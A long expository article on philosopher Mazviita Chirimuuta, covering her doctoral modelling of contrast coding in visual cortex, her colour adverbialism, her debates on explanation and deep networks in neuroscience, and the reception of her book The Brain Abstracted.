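# Mazviita Chirimuuta: from vision science to the philosophy of neuroscience and debates about AI

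## Training in vision science and the move into philosophy

Mazviita Chirimuuta is a British philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh. She writes about how brain scientists simplify the brain to study it, and how much their models can establish about brains and minds. She began as a vision scientist at Cambridge, where she wrote computer simulations of cells in the visual system. She has since published two philosophy books, one on colour and the other, *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), on simplification in neuroscience.

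People who discuss AI seek out Chirimuuta because one common argument for thinking machines relies on neuroscience. It holds that if the brain is a kind of computer, a suitable computer could have whatever mental life a brain has. *Why the brain is not a computer*, a podcast interview with her (Cooperrider, 2026), covers her early cell models as well as the claims that machines are close to consciousness and that people may soon upload their minds. She has also appeared twice at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival to cast doubt on the prospects for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person (University of Edinburgh, 2024).

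Chirimuuta took her first degree in philosophy and psychology at the University of Bristol, then received a doctorate in vision science from Cambridge in 2004. *Mazviita Chirimuuta wins the 2025 Lakatos Award!* (2025), the London School of Economics' announcement of a prize for her book *The Brain Abstracted*, lists the posts that followed. She held postdoctoral positions in perceptual psychology and in philosophy, including at Monash University in Australia and Washington University in St. Louis. From 2011 to 2020 she taught History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Pittsburgh, first as assistant and then as associate professor. In February 2020, *Five senior hires for Edinburgh* (2020), a post on the philosophy profession blog Leiter Reports, named her as one of five people joining the University of Edinburgh as Senior Lecturers, a British rank close to associate professor.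 Her Edinburgh staff page, *Mazviita Chirimuuta*, still gives that title.

### Measuring what people see

Her doctoral supervisor, David Tolhurst, had been recording since the 1970s from neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Apocalyptic Technology*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–6 series, Chirimuuta said that her research with him combined psychophysics, which measures the limits of what people can see, with computer simulation of V1 neurons. She and Tolhurst wanted to know whether the simulated neurons would predict the limits they measured in people.

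Most of the work concerned contrast. The contrast of a grating, a pattern of alternating light and dark bars, is the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest points divided by the sum of the two brightnesses. It runs from 0 for a uniform grey to 1 for the strongest possible pattern. To find the smallest difference in contrast a person can see, experimenters briefly show the same pattern twice, once with a little extra contrast, and the observer says which display had the extra. A computer adjusts the increment from trial to trial to find the threshold, which is the increment at which the observer is right about 75% of the time.

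A faint base pattern makes an increase in contrast easier to see than it would be on a blank screen, and a strong one makes it harder. The threshold therefore falls and then rises as base contrast increases, forming a curve that vision scientists call the dipper function.

Earlier researchers had found the dipper with gratings, which resemble almost nothing in ordinary life. In *Contrast masking and facilitation in human psychophysical experiments using natural scene stimuli*, Chirimuuta and Tolhurst (2004) used photographs of a street and a garden, along with two random-dot patterns filtered to share some simple statistics with natural images. Both observers produced a dip with all four images, though it was shallower than with gratings. The dip was deepest for the random dots, where one observer's threshold fell 8 decibels, a factor of about 2.5. A simulated V1 cell designed for gratings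 fitted the photograph results well but consistently underestimated the dip for the random dots. Chirimuuta and Tolhurst took this as a sign that similar neural mechanisms handle gratings and natural scenes. With two observers and four images, the result was modest, but it bore on the assumption that justified the approach, which was that scientists can learn something about responses to the visible world by studying responses to very simple patterns.

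### The linear model and the contrast-response curve

That assumption rests on the linear model, in which a neuron's response is a weighted sum of the light falling on different parts of its field of view:

R = w1·L1 + w2·L2 + … + wk·Lk

Each L is the amount of light at one point. The weight w is positive where light excites the cell, negative where light suppresses it, and zero everywhere else. If a cell is linear like this, doubling the contrast of a pattern doubles the response, and the response to two patterns shown together equals the sum of the responses to each alone. Any image can be broken down into gratings of different widths, orientations and strengths, so an experimenter who knows how a linear cell responds to gratings can calculate its response to a face or a forest.

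Real V1 cells depart from this in several ways, and one of the plainest is that their responses level off. The standard description of how a cell's mean response R depends on contrast c is

R = Rmax·c^n / (c50^n + c^n)

where Rmax is the largest response the cell can give, c50 is the contrast that produces half of it, and n sets how steeply the curve rises. Take a cell with Rmax of 50 spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal), n of 2 and c50 of 0.2. At a contrast of 0.1 the formula gives 50 × 0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 10 spikes. At 0.2 it gives 25, and at 0.4 it gives 40. A further doubling, to 0.8, adds only 7 more. A linear cell that fired 10 spikes at 0.1 would fire 20, 40 and 80 at the later steps.

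The shape of the curve may explain the dipper. Suppose, as a first approximation, that a person notices an increment once it raises the cell's response by a fixed number of spikes. Adding 0.05 of contrast to a blank screen raises the response of the cell above by about 3 spikes. The same increment raises it by 8 on a base of 0.1, where the curve is steep, and by fewer than 2 on a base of 0.4. An increment should therefore be easiest to see on a faint base and hardest on a strong one, as observers find.

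### Adding noise, and a way of reading the response

The approximation ignores how unreliable V1 neurons are. When the same grating is shown repeatedly, a neuron's spike count varies, with a variance about twice the mean. The cell that averages 25 spikes at a contrast of 0.2 will often give 18 or 32, so a single count is poor evidence of what was on the screen. A single neuron also distinguishes contrasts over only about a tenfold range, whereas people distinguish them over about a 300-fold range. The brain must somehow combine many noisy cells, each useful over a different part of that range.

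The Cambridge group simulated this. In the earliest version, Clatworthy, Chirimuuta and colleagues (2001), in *Computer models of contrast coding by pools of neurons*, took contrast thresholds from recordings of cat neurons and gave them to 18 model cells. On each of 10,000 trials per contrast, the program drew a random spike count for every cell and then worked backwards to the contrast, using Bayes' theorem:

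P(c | r) = P(r | c)·P(c) / P(r)

The probability that the contrast was c, given the responses r, depends on how likely c is to produce those responses and on how common c is. The program's estimate was the contrast with the highest probability. A version that kept track of which cell produced each spike was about 1.5 times as accurate as one that added all the spikes together.

Clatworthy, Chirimuuta and colleagues (2003) reported in the full paper, *Coding of the contrasts in natural images by populations of neurons*, that the cat population was most accurate at the contrasts that occur most often in natural images, while the macaque population was most accurate at slightly higher ones. Chirimuuta, Clatworthy and Tolhurst (2003) followed this up in *Computer simulation of the role of priors in the visual cortex*. When they gave the model cells the range of c50 values found in real animals,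 instead of an evenly spread set, accuracy peaked near the common contrasts, although the model had no table of how common each contrast is. The overall gain was small, from 2.1 bits of information about natural contrasts to 2.2 with the monkey settings and 2.4 with the cat settings (one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question). It is hard to see how a brain could store such a table and consult it on every glance, but the result suggested that an animal's visual system might hold the same knowledge in the settings of its cells.

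### The two papers of 2005

Chirimuuta and Tolhurst then published two papers in 2005 that compared such models with human observers. In the first, they tested whether a Bayesian model of V1 could account for how people discriminate contrasts. For the simplest case, telling a faint grating from a blank screen, they measured how steeply the model's success rate rose with contrast. The usual measure of this steepness is about 3 for people. The model's value was between 1.75 and 1.99 with anywhere from 1 to 23 neurons. When they altered the contrast-response curve so that a cell did not respond until contrast passed a threshold, the value rose to between 2.25 and 4.20, which includes the human value. They suggested that the standard curve, which has no threshold, might be seriously inadequate as a description of V1 cells.

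A decade later that conclusion failed. May and Solomon, in *Connecting psychophysical performance to neuronal response properties II*, replaced the simulations with equations. In the model a blank screen produces no spikes at all, so if the grating produces even one, the answer is certain to be right. If it produces none, the model has to guess and is right half the time:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.5·P(no spikes)

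At low contrasts the mean response grows roughly as c^n. When Chirimuuta and Tolhurst worked through the probability of getting no spikes, they found that the steepness of the model's performance was close to n. They had set n to 2 in all their runs with the standard curve, so they kept getting a steepness of about 2. Setting n near 3 would have given the human value without a threshold.

May and Solomon thought the Cambridge simulations had made a substantial contribution, and their equations confirmed several of the group's other findings. The simulations had shown that a cell codes contrast most precisely a little below its c50. The equations put this peak where the cell gives a third of its maximum response, at a contrast of about 0.14 for the cell worked through above. But May and Solomon complained that the simulations gave little insight into why any of these results arose. Chirimuuta's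 later work contrasts simple models that scientists understand with complex ones that they do not. This case shows that scientists do not always fully understand a simple model either. The Cambridge model had only a few parameters and its makers knew every line of it, but they still misread the cause of one of its main results.

The second 2005 paper dealt with a different task, identifying a contrast seen on its own. Tolhurst and Chirimuuta (2004), in *The accuracy with which human observers identify the contrast of sinusoidal gratings*, had already described the experiment at a conference. Observers saw gratings at two to eight different contrasts in random order, for half a second each, and pressed a numbered key to identify each contrast. They made no mistakes with four well-spaced contrasts, which corresponds to 2 bits of information, but began to make errors with five or more. The best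 scores were 2.22 bits for observer "DJT" and 2.37 for "MC" (the initials of Tolhurst and Chirimuuta), equivalent to telling four or five levels apart. A single V1 neuron conveys only 0.5 to 1 bit in the same time, but Tolhurst and Chirimuuta estimated that a group of neurons firing at most about 140 spikes in total could explain the observers' performance. The 2005 paper connected this task with the older discrimination task. According to its subtitle, Bayesian models of V1 "show correspondence between discrimination and identification performance".

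### Why the simplicity of the models troubled her

Chirimuuta's doctorate was productive by the standards of the field, but in her lecture she recalled finding the enterprise curious. The literature on visual cortex was full of intricate detail, and the models that she and her colleagues hoped would capture it were, she said, "trivially simple". Researchers had known since the 1990s that the data did not quite fit the linear model, in particular because neighbouring neurons influenced one another more than anyone had expected. The laboratory kept the linear core and added corrections, hoping eventually to predict responses to realistic images. The corrections had some success, but Tolhurst was never really happy with them and kept tinkering.

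She was struck by how much the laboratory's work depended on the hope that the brain was simple underneath. Tolhurst had studied these cells for his whole career and did not feel he had figured them out. If a single cell was that hard, the prospects for understanding a whole brain looked poor, unless a straightforward mathematical principle, such as the linear model, lay beneath the apparent complexity. She argued that the members of the laboratory therefore needed to believe in this simplicity, because otherwise they had no reason to expect linear models to work. None of their experiments tested the belief directly. When a model fit poorly, they adjusted the model and went on expecting simplicity. About fifteen years later, she returned to the subject and found that other laboratories were predicting the same cells' responses far better with deep networks, which are artificial neural networks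 whose many layers of connections are learned from data. This made her earlier puzzle about simplicity more pressing.

Chirimuuta has said that she moved into philosophy because she was more concerned with how to interpret the results of neuroscience than with doing the science herself. She added that the public often hears about scientific results as if their philosophical meaning were obvious, as in headlines announcing that an experiment has proved free will an illusion.

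### The receptive field as a philosophical problem

She gave that account some twenty years after the event and after writing a book about simplification, so hindsight may have sharpened it. But the same worry already appears in *The Embedded Neuron, the Enactive Field?*, a 2009 chapter she wrote at Monash with the philosopher Ian Gold. Chirimuuta and Gold examined the receptive field, the part of the scene to which a neuron responds, together with the kind of pattern that makes it respond. They proposed that philosophers of neuroscience should examine the science's central concepts, as philosophers of physics and biology already do for theirs.

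The physiologist Haldan Hartline coined the term "receptive field" in 1938. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel gave the concept its classical form around 1960, when they mapped V1 cells in anaesthetised cats by flashing small spots of light. In the cells they called simple, they found elongated regions where light raised the firing rate, next to regions where a dark spot did. To explain this, they proposed that each simple cell adds up signals from a row of cells at an earlier stage. In this account, the receptive field is a fixed property of the cell, so modellers can write it down as a set of weights and build complicated receptive fields out of simpler ones. The most popular version of the linear model, the Gabor model, uses a wave pattern that fades out on either side of a centre.

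Later experiments did not fit the linear model. In 1989, the physiologist A. B. Bonds showed a cell the grating that excited it most and laid over it a second grating to which the cell was poorly tuned. A linear cell's response should have changed little, but the response dropped, apparently because other neurons that did respond to the second grating were inhibiting the cell. Other researchers found that patterns outside the classical receptive field, which could not drive a cell on their own, could still raise or lower its response to a pattern inside. If so, a cell's receptive field depends partly on what else is in view, and mapping it with isolated spots measures the cell in one rather special situation. Tolhurst himself estimated, in a personal communication cited by Chirimuuta and Gold, that the Gabor model accounts for roughly half of the behaviour of simple cells in anaesthetised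 animals.

A scientist can take that figure as a reason to build a better model, but Chirimuuta and Gold also asked why the missing half had come to matter when it did. New techniques were part of the answer, since recording from inside a cell shows inhibition that older electrodes missed. They also raised the possibility that researchers who expected simple, fixed receptive fields had seen the complicated behaviour all along and put it down to noise. They did not press the point or argue that neuroscientists should give up the receptive field. They set out some ways visual theory could absorb the new data, and described their purpose as contributing to the beginning of a discussion.

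## Work at Pittsburgh on colour and on explanation in neuroscience

At Pittsburgh, Chirimuuta turned from the receptive field to the much older question of what colours are. Her first book, *Outside Color* (MIT Press, 2015), drew on vision science to argue that philosophers had been looking for colours in the wrong places. Penguin Random House's listing dates the book to July 2017, but philosophers were already debating it at a conference in 2016.

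### Where colours belong

In a line that The New Republic quoted, Chirimuuta wrote that colour "hovers uneasily" between sensation and objective fact. The colour a thing appears to have depends on more than the thing itself. The same grey squiggle can look whitish on one background and purplish on another. If one background shows its true colour, people must be under an illusion whenever they see it against any other. This makes it hard to say that redness belongs to a tomato as its roundness does, which is what most people assume. Yet colours do not seem to be inside people's heads either, since they appear on the surfaces of things.

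Jonathan Cohen's review of *Outside Color* sets out the main positions on what colours are. Realists identify colours with properties of objects, and many choose reflectance, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. Irrealists hold that nothing has a colour. Relationalists, including Cohen, hold that colours depend on a relation between an object and a perceiver, so the same object can be whitish for a viewer in one setting and purplish in another without contradiction.

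Chirimuuta's answer is an unusual form of relationalism, because she defines colours as properties of perceptual interactions and not of objects. An interaction requires a perceiver whose visual system can tell wavelengths apart, and a stimulus with differences in wavelength that the system can use. Redness is then a property of the event of someone's seeing a tomato. She calls the position colour adverbialism, because it treats colour words as describing how a person perceives, much as an adverb describes how a person walks. She titled a blog post on the idea *Sensing Bluely*. Some other adverbialists place the event entirely in the mind, but on her view it extends from the object to the brain. The exception is hallucination, where there is no object and the colour belongs to events in the brain alone.

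### What colour vision does

Her scientific evidence concerns what colour vision does besides showing people colours. In *The Indecisive Murmur of Colour*, another post about the book, she listed detecting and identifying objects, perceiving depth, perceiving the motion of complex objects and recognising shadows. A shadow on a lawn makes the grass darker but leaves it green, while at the edge of a path both brightness and hue usually change. A visual system that compares changes in brightness with changes in hue can tell a shadow from an edge, even if the person pays no attention to the green. Chirimuuta and the vision scientist Frederick Kingdom published a paper on the uses of colour vision in 2015.

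She concluded that colour vision is not a separate channel for assigning colours to surfaces. She also took a pragmatist view of perception, which she thought was widely shared among colour scientists. On this view, perception succeeds when it guides action well, and it need not copy the world. The squiggle therefore does not mislead anyone, but misperception still occurs, for instance when the difference in wavelength is too small for a viewer to pick out an object.

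Cohen praises her account of the science but doubts that it counts against realism. He seems right that a realist can accept that the brain uses colour to find shapes and shadows, and still hold that tomatoes are red. He also seems right that someone who judges perception by its usefulness can still ask whether it is accurate.

Her argument about similarity is stronger. Blue is more like purple than like green, yet the reflectances of typical blue, purple and green objects show no such ordering. Two leading realists, Alex Byrne and David Hilbert, answered that blue and purple things share a bluish hue that green things lack. Chirimuuta objected that they cannot say what makes a reflectance bluish without mentioning how brains respond to it. Adam Pautz (2016), in *Are Colors Outside or Inside?*, agrees, and adds that Byrne and Hilbert's answer fails for three shades of red, where the first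 may be closer to the second than to the third although all are reddish. These arguments count against identifying colours with reflectances, but they give no reason to prefer Chirimuuta's view to Cohen's, which also brings in the perceiver.

### Whether an event can be red

Pautz's own objection starts from the fact that, to someone looking at the tomato, one thing seems both red and round. If the redness belongs to the interaction and the roundness to the tomato, it is unclear why the two seem to go together, since the interaction is not round.

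Cohen raises a related problem. If a person sees a red triangle and a blue square at once, then on Chirimuuta's account that single event of seeing has both redness and blueness. Nothing then distinguishes it from seeing a blue triangle and a red square. Chirimuuta suggested to him in conversation that a perceptual event might involve only one object, which would put the triangle and the square in separate events. Cohen answered that one object can have parts of different colours, so she would have to limit each event to something of a single uniform colour. She would then be using colours to pick out the events that are supposed to explain what colours are.

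In 2017 the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* ran a symposium on the book. Joshua Gert (2017), in *Outside Color from Just Outside*, shared Chirimuuta's pragmatism and adverbialism but wanted to apply adverbialism more narrowly. A white wall looks bluish at dusk and yellowish by lamplight, but people still call it white. Gert would apply adverbialism to the changing appearances and treat the whiteness as a property of the wall.

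In the book, Chirimuuta defends her view by arguing that experience presents the wall as stable, and the colour as bound up with the wall, but doesn't show that the colour itself is stable. She cites the Ganzfeld, an even field of light with no objects in it, where colour seems much less obviously to be out in the world. Her argument may explain why colours seem as permanent as the objects people see them on, but it gives Gert little reason to stop calling the wall white.

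Chirimuuta told Nautilus that the bigger question underlying the debate about colour was whether all knowledge is subjective, given that it comes through the senses. She had also begun to write about senses other than sight. In a 2014 chapter, she and Mark Paterson, who studies touch, discussed sensory substitution, in which a device turns camera images into touches or sounds for a blind user. The chapter's title refers to a question that William Molyneux put to John Locke in the 17th century about whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they already knew by touch. Chirimuuta and Paterson asked a version of it about method, and considered whether a single theory of perception could cover several senses. She later used touch as her model for scientific knowledge.

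### What a neural computation is for

In the same years Chirimuuta worked on what counts as an explanation in neuroscience. Many philosophers hold that explaining something the brain does means describing the parts of the mechanism responsible, their activities and how they fit together. In 2011 David Kaplan extended this view to computational models. On his criterion, model-to-mechanism mapping, a model explains only if its variables stand for parts or activities of the real mechanism and its equations stand for causal relations among them. He thought models like the Gabor model of V1 cells described the data without explaining it.

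Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argued that neuroscientists often give explanations of another kind. One of her examples was the normalisation model, which David Heeger proposed for V1 in 1992. It keeps the linear model's weighted sum but divides it by the combined activity of a pool of neighbouring cells. In simplified form,

R = Rmax·d^n / (σ^n + d1^n + d2^n + … + dk^n)

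where d is the cell's own weighted sum, d1 to dk are those of the pool, and σ is a constant. Take a cell with Rmax of 50 spikes, n of 2 and σ of 0.2, and suppose that a grating it prefers adds 0.04 both to the top of the fraction and to the pool. The cell gives 50 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04), or 25 spikes. Now lay over it a stronger grating that this cell ignores but its neighbours do not, adding 0.16 to the pool. The response falls to 50 × 0.04 / 0.24, or about 8. The model thus reproduces the suppression that Bonds found in 1989 and the linear model could not explain.

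Heeger and Matteo Carandini later called normalisation a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that the brain applies in many settings. Different circuits can carry it out, so Chirimuuta concluded that examining any one of them does little to explain the operation. She compared models of such computations to the minimal models of other sciences, which leave out almost everything about a system except what it shares with others that behave the same way.

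In what Chirimuuta calls an efficient coding explanation, researchers identify the function that neurons compute and use information theory to explain why that function is a good one to compute. Normalisation, for example, divides each neuron's response by the activity of a pool of neurons. This keeps each neuron within its limited range of firing rates and preserves the ratios between neurons' responses, which carry information about the pattern in view.

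For the Gabor model the reason is mathematical. A filter that locates a striped pattern precisely must be vague about how fine the stripes are, and the reverse. If Δx is the uncertainty about position and Δf the uncertainty about the number of stripes per unit of distance, then

Δx · Δf ≥ 1/(4π)

and Gabor functions, in their full mathematical form, reach this limit exactly. The Cambridge result that V1 cells' settings suit the contrasts of natural scenes is an explanation in the same spirit. The Gabor model can also answer questions about what would happen if things were different, such as how the response would change if the stripes were wider, although none of its terms stands for a synapse or a neighbouring cell.

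*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* defends the mechanists, arguing that the variety of circuits does not mean that describing them explains little. A mechanist does not need the same mechanism to underlie every case of normalisation. Spring-driven clocks and quartz clocks keep time in different ways, and describing the mechanism of each explains how it does so.

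That reply defends mechanistic explanation in each particular case, but it does not answer Chirimuuta's question. A complete wiring diagram of one V1 circuit would show how its cells perform division, but not what benefit the operation brings. Her own explanations have a different gap, because an operation's usefulness does not establish that neurons perform it for that reason. Establishing that requires evidence about evolution or development.

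### Deep networks in V1

When Chirimuuta returned to V1, she found researchers using deep networks, which again raised the question of why neurons compute one function and not another. Most of these networks were convolutional, the kind used in face recognition, and passed an image through several layers of small filters. Researchers give such a network the images that an animal saw, and a program gradually adjusts the filters until the outputs match the recorded responses. They then test the network on new images. This method doesn't require them to assume that V1 cells add up light or perform any other particular operation.

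She emailed Tolhurst about the networks, and by her account he agreed that the new methods worked but said that "it means giving up on science".

Chirimuuta developed this reaction into an argument, which she presented at Pittsburgh in February 2019 and published in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020). The linear model, she wrote, predicts responses to dots and bars fairly well but fails on photographs. Normalisation and similar corrections also fell short with natural images. Convolutional networks did much better. In 2016 Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained them on the responses of the retina's output cells to 25 minutes of moving images. A network trained only on white noise, which looks like the snow on an untuned television, predicted responses to films of real scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. In 2019 Santiago Cadena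 and colleagues reported that their networks predicted V1 responses better than the best older models.

To describe what the networks lack, Chirimuuta borrowed a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing exact calculations. One of her examples comes from the motor cortex, where researchers decode neural activity to control a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades they used a method that adds up the directions that the neurons prefer, weighting each direction d by the neuron's firing rate r:

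Movement = r1·d1 + r2·d2 + … + rk·dk

If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 30 spikes and one that prefers "left" fires 10, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees left of straight down. It is easy to see that more spikes from the second neuron would turn the movement further left. The method rests on false assumptions, including that the preferred directions are evenly spread. A recurrent network, which has feedback loops, controls a cursor faster and more accurately than the best linear decoder, but its builders cannot describe, even roughly, how the movement depends on the firing rates.

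Chirimuuta holds that the networks are accurate and opaque for the same reason. The function a V1 cell computes is complicated, and a network predicts well because it comes close to that function. But the function is spread across the network's connection weights, so no one can read it from them, draw it as a circuit or ask whether it would be efficient. Scientists can therefore predict what the cell will do without learning why it computes this function rather than another.

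She expects the trade-off to be permanent, because even a trained network's full equation would have too many terms for anyone to get a feel for the cell by looking at it. This is a good reason to think that a deep network will always be harder to understand than the linear model. But it is a weaker reason to think that networks will stay too opaque to be instructive, particularly since de Regt allows that a theory can become intelligible as scientists gain new skills and concepts.

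It is also odd to claim that a false model of V1 gives more understanding than an accurate one. Philosophers such as Kareem Khalifa think that understanding something depends on having true beliefs about it. Chirimuuta accepts the oddity. She thinks people can understand something as complicated as a brain only through models that simplify and distort it to make it manageable.

### Whether networks can explain

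Other researchers think that deep networks can do more than predict. The neuroscientist Omri Barak argues that by analysing how a trained recurrent network works, researchers can form complex but interpretable hypotheses about how real circuits perform the same task. Chirimuuta grants that this gives some insight, though it does not recover the whole function.

James DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT instead uses networks meant to resemble the brain's visual pathway, stage by stage. Researchers train a network to classify images and then look for correspondences between its units and the neurons along the pathway. If they find them, they can at least begin to answer Chirimuuta's question: the neurons may respond as they do because such responses are good for recognising objects. Chirimuuta confines her main claim to networks used purely as tools for finding a function, so this work limits where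 the trade-off applies more than it refutes it.

In 2019 the same laboratory used a network model of V4, a later visual area, to design images that would excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Its members suggested that being able to control neurons in this way is a form of understanding. Chirimuuta objects that this merely redefines the word. Most drivers, for example, can control a car without knowing much about its engine.

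In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Jessica Thompson traces much of the controversy to disagreement about what counts as progress in neuroscience. One goal she considers is to explain intelligent capacities such as object recognition. A network that can recognise objects is a more plausible starting point for such an explanation than a formula for one cell's response to gratings, however easy the formula is to understand.

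In her 2025–6 lecture, Chirimuuta said that neuroscientists had begun to predict responses to visual stimuli with foundation models, which, like the models behind ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of data, and that these outperform most traditional models. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the situation to the thousand years in which astronomers predicted the planets' positions with epicycles, or circles upon circles. It cites a network that learned to predict planetary motion from simulated orbits without recovering the laws that govern it.

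Researchers now study such networks much as they study brains, by measuring what single units respond to and disabling parts of the circuit. *Trading Places*, another essay in The Transmitter, doubts that this will produce understanding on its own. Researchers can record every unit in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like, so when they still cannot explain what the network does, a shortage of data can hardly be the reason.

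## The Brain Abstracted and its critics

By the time Chirimuuta was writing about deep networks, she had changed her view of what computational models show about the brain. In her 2014 paper, she had asked why neurons compute the functions they do. In 2018 she spent a sabbatical year reading early twentieth-century neurology and philosophy of science, and in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) she credits that reading with "a substantial turnaround" in her views. She now doubted that a successful computational model shows that the brain computes.

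In the book she argues that the brain is too complicated for anyone to study without simplifying it, and that the ideas that have dominated neuroscience are best understood as ways of simplifying it. She thinks it is a mistake to take the simplified version for the brain itself, and that mistake matters to philosophers who draw conclusions about perception or free action from neuroscience. In her précis of *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta imagines a science that had only ever modelled objects falling without air resistance. Its results would not help anyone explain why things float and glide. She does not think neuroscience is quite that limited.

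The book won the 2024 Nayef Al-Rodhan International Prize in Transdisciplinary Philosophy, worth £20,000, and the 2025 Lakatos Award, worth £10,000. Daniel Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, called it a landmark in the philosophy of neuroscience but raised some serious objections. In May 2024 four philosophers discussed it with her on the Brains Blog. The journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* later published a further set of commentaries, which Philipp Haueis (2026) summarises in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*.

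### Three ways to simplify a brain

The human brain has around 85 billion neurons and about as many supporting cells, called glia. Each neuron in the cortex connects to roughly 10,000 other cells. Researchers once expected a handful of proteins to account for what happens at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, but they have found 2,000 to 3,000. A grain of salt also has an enormous number of parts, but there are only two kinds, arranged in a regular pattern. Neurons differ from one another and change with experience, so a brain is never in exactly the same state twice. Experimenters usually treat the resulting variation in a neuron's responses as noise and average it out.

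Chirimuuta describes three ways in which scientists make this manageable, one of which is mathematics. Philosophers call it abstraction when a model leaves out a detail, such as air resistance on a falling body, and idealisation when it includes something the modeller knows to be false, such as an infinite breeding population in a genetic model. Chirimuuta argues that even a very elaborate mathematical model simplifies. She borrows the philosopher Henri Bergson's example of counting fifty sheep, which requires a person to ignore the differences by which the shepherd tells them apart.

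Another way is reduction, in which scientists study a part separately, such as a slice of brain tissue in a dish, and hope to explain the whole from its parts. They may also keep the brain whole and simplify the stimulus, as the Cambridge laboratory did with gratings. Both methods assume that the part, or the response, is much the same in ordinary conditions. This assumption is risky for brains because neurons adapt to what an experimenter shows them. If an animal sees only simple patterns, its neurons may respond more simply than they would to a forest.

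The last is analogy. Scientists compare the brain to a machine, which is simpler and has a known purpose. They use that purpose to decide which details to ignore.

Chirimuuta does not object to simplification itself. She faults the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro attempt to simulate a mammal's cortex on a supercomputer, for not simplifying enough. She is concerned with why simple models appeal to scientists. Galileo thought that the universe was written in mathematics, so a simple law had a good chance of being true. Chirimuuta sides with the physicist Pierre Duhem, who thought that scientists choose simple formulas because their minds are weak. Researchers in her old laboratory had needed to believe that the visual cortex was simple underneath, but on Duhem's view a simple model can be useful even if the cortex is not simple.

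This leaves open how to tell a good simplification from a bad one. Nedah Nemati, one of the commentators Haueis summarises, thinks the answer depends on the particular experiment and on the material properties of the researchers' tools.

### Reflex theory

A tap just below the kneecap stretches a muscle. A sensory nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, a motor nerve carries one back, and the leg kicks. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many researchers hoped to explain everything the brain does in the same way. In their theory, the brain links sensations to movements through similar reflex arcs, and complicated behaviour consists of many reflexes, some of them learned, working together.

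Arcs of this kind do explain spinal reflexes, which gave the theory an early success. Chirimuuta attributes part of its appeal to the resemblance between its method and that of classical physics, where researchers had made great progress by breaking things into simple components and working out how these combine. The experiments may also have helped sustain the theory. Physiologists often cut or damaged one part of an animal's nervous system to study another, which made the parts look more sharply divided than they are in a healthy animal. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty objected in 1942 that such experiments reveal an organism in a pathological state.

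Chirimuuta thinks the theory failed largely because it assumed that a reflex works in much the same way in isolation as in a whole, active animal. Critics at the time complained that it grossly underestimated the complexity of the brain, and that a collection of fixed reactions could not explain an animal's ability to direct its own behaviour. Even so, the theory remained dominant until the middle of the twentieth century, when neuroscientists replaced it with another simplification, the computational theory.

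Burnston finds this kind of history too tidy. He thinks Chirimuuta treats each framework as a fixed idea that flourishes and then gives way to the next, whereas scientists often revise and combine their ideas. She herself acknowledges that the idea of the reflex survives, through research on conditioning, in modern reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Burnston also objects to her account of reduction. He and other philosophers who favour explanation by mechanisms break a system into parts but accept that the parts behave differently in different contexts. He adds that she simply assumes deep networks are unintelligible, although researchers are trying to describe more briefly how they work.

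These are fair criticisms. The failure of reflex theory is good evidence against treating the brain as a set of fixed, independent units, but weaker evidence against the more flexible kind of analysis that Burnston defends.

### What the computer analogy allows

In the 1930s Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had turned to biology, tried to write equations directly for processes such as the electrical spike of a neuron. Digital computers soon offered another approach. As Chirimuuta recounts in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that one could describe the brain as taking inputs, performing mathematical operations on them and producing outputs.

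She explains the value of the comparison using the work of Mary Hesse, a philosopher who studied analogies in science. Hesse distinguished the ways two things are alike from the ways they differ. A neuroscientist who compares a brain to a computer can concentrate on the likenesses and temporarily ignore the chemistry and most of the anatomy. The vision scientist David Marr thought this was essential, and remarked that researchers would never explain flight by learning more and more about feathers.

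Marr's own model of certain cells in the retina shows how this works. It uses an operation called the Laplacian of Gaussian, which blurs an image slightly and then finds where the brightness changes abruptly. Leave out the blurring and take a row of six points with brightnesses

1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5

For each of the four inner points, add the brightnesses of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. The results are

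0, 4, −4, 0

and the edge lies where the sign changes. The model thus suggests what the cells contribute to vision, which is to help find edges, and it does so without mentioning a single molecule.

Marr held that the cells themselves compute this function. Chirimuuta calls this the literal interpretation and says it is dominant in neuroscience and the philosophy of cognitive science. On her own analogical interpretation, the function describes what she calls an ideal pattern, a tidied version of the cells' activity that scientists produce through their experiments and models. The brain and the computer share this pattern. The model may predict and explain well, but it does not follow that the brain literally carries out the computation.

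A literal reading also hides important differences. The nervous system lacks a computer's clear division between input, processing and output. Engineers build digital computers so that programmers can ignore most of the hardware, but in living tissue what a part does usually depends closely on what it is made of and how it is arranged.

### Whether the brain literally computes

In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Mark Sprevak accepts that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies. His first example is a pocket calculator. Addition applies to every pair of numbers, however large, but a calculator can handle only those that fit on it. Saying that it computes addition is therefore an idealisation, yet nobody doubts that calculators compute.

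His other example is ordinary software. A programmer writes a readable series of steps, and a program called an optimising compiler translates it for the machine. The compiler may reorder the steps or replace a calculation with a table of answers, and the result is often incomprehensible. Programmers still say that the computer is running the algorithm they wrote. Sprevak concludes that simplification is normal even for systems that definitely compute, so it is not evidence that brains do not compute.

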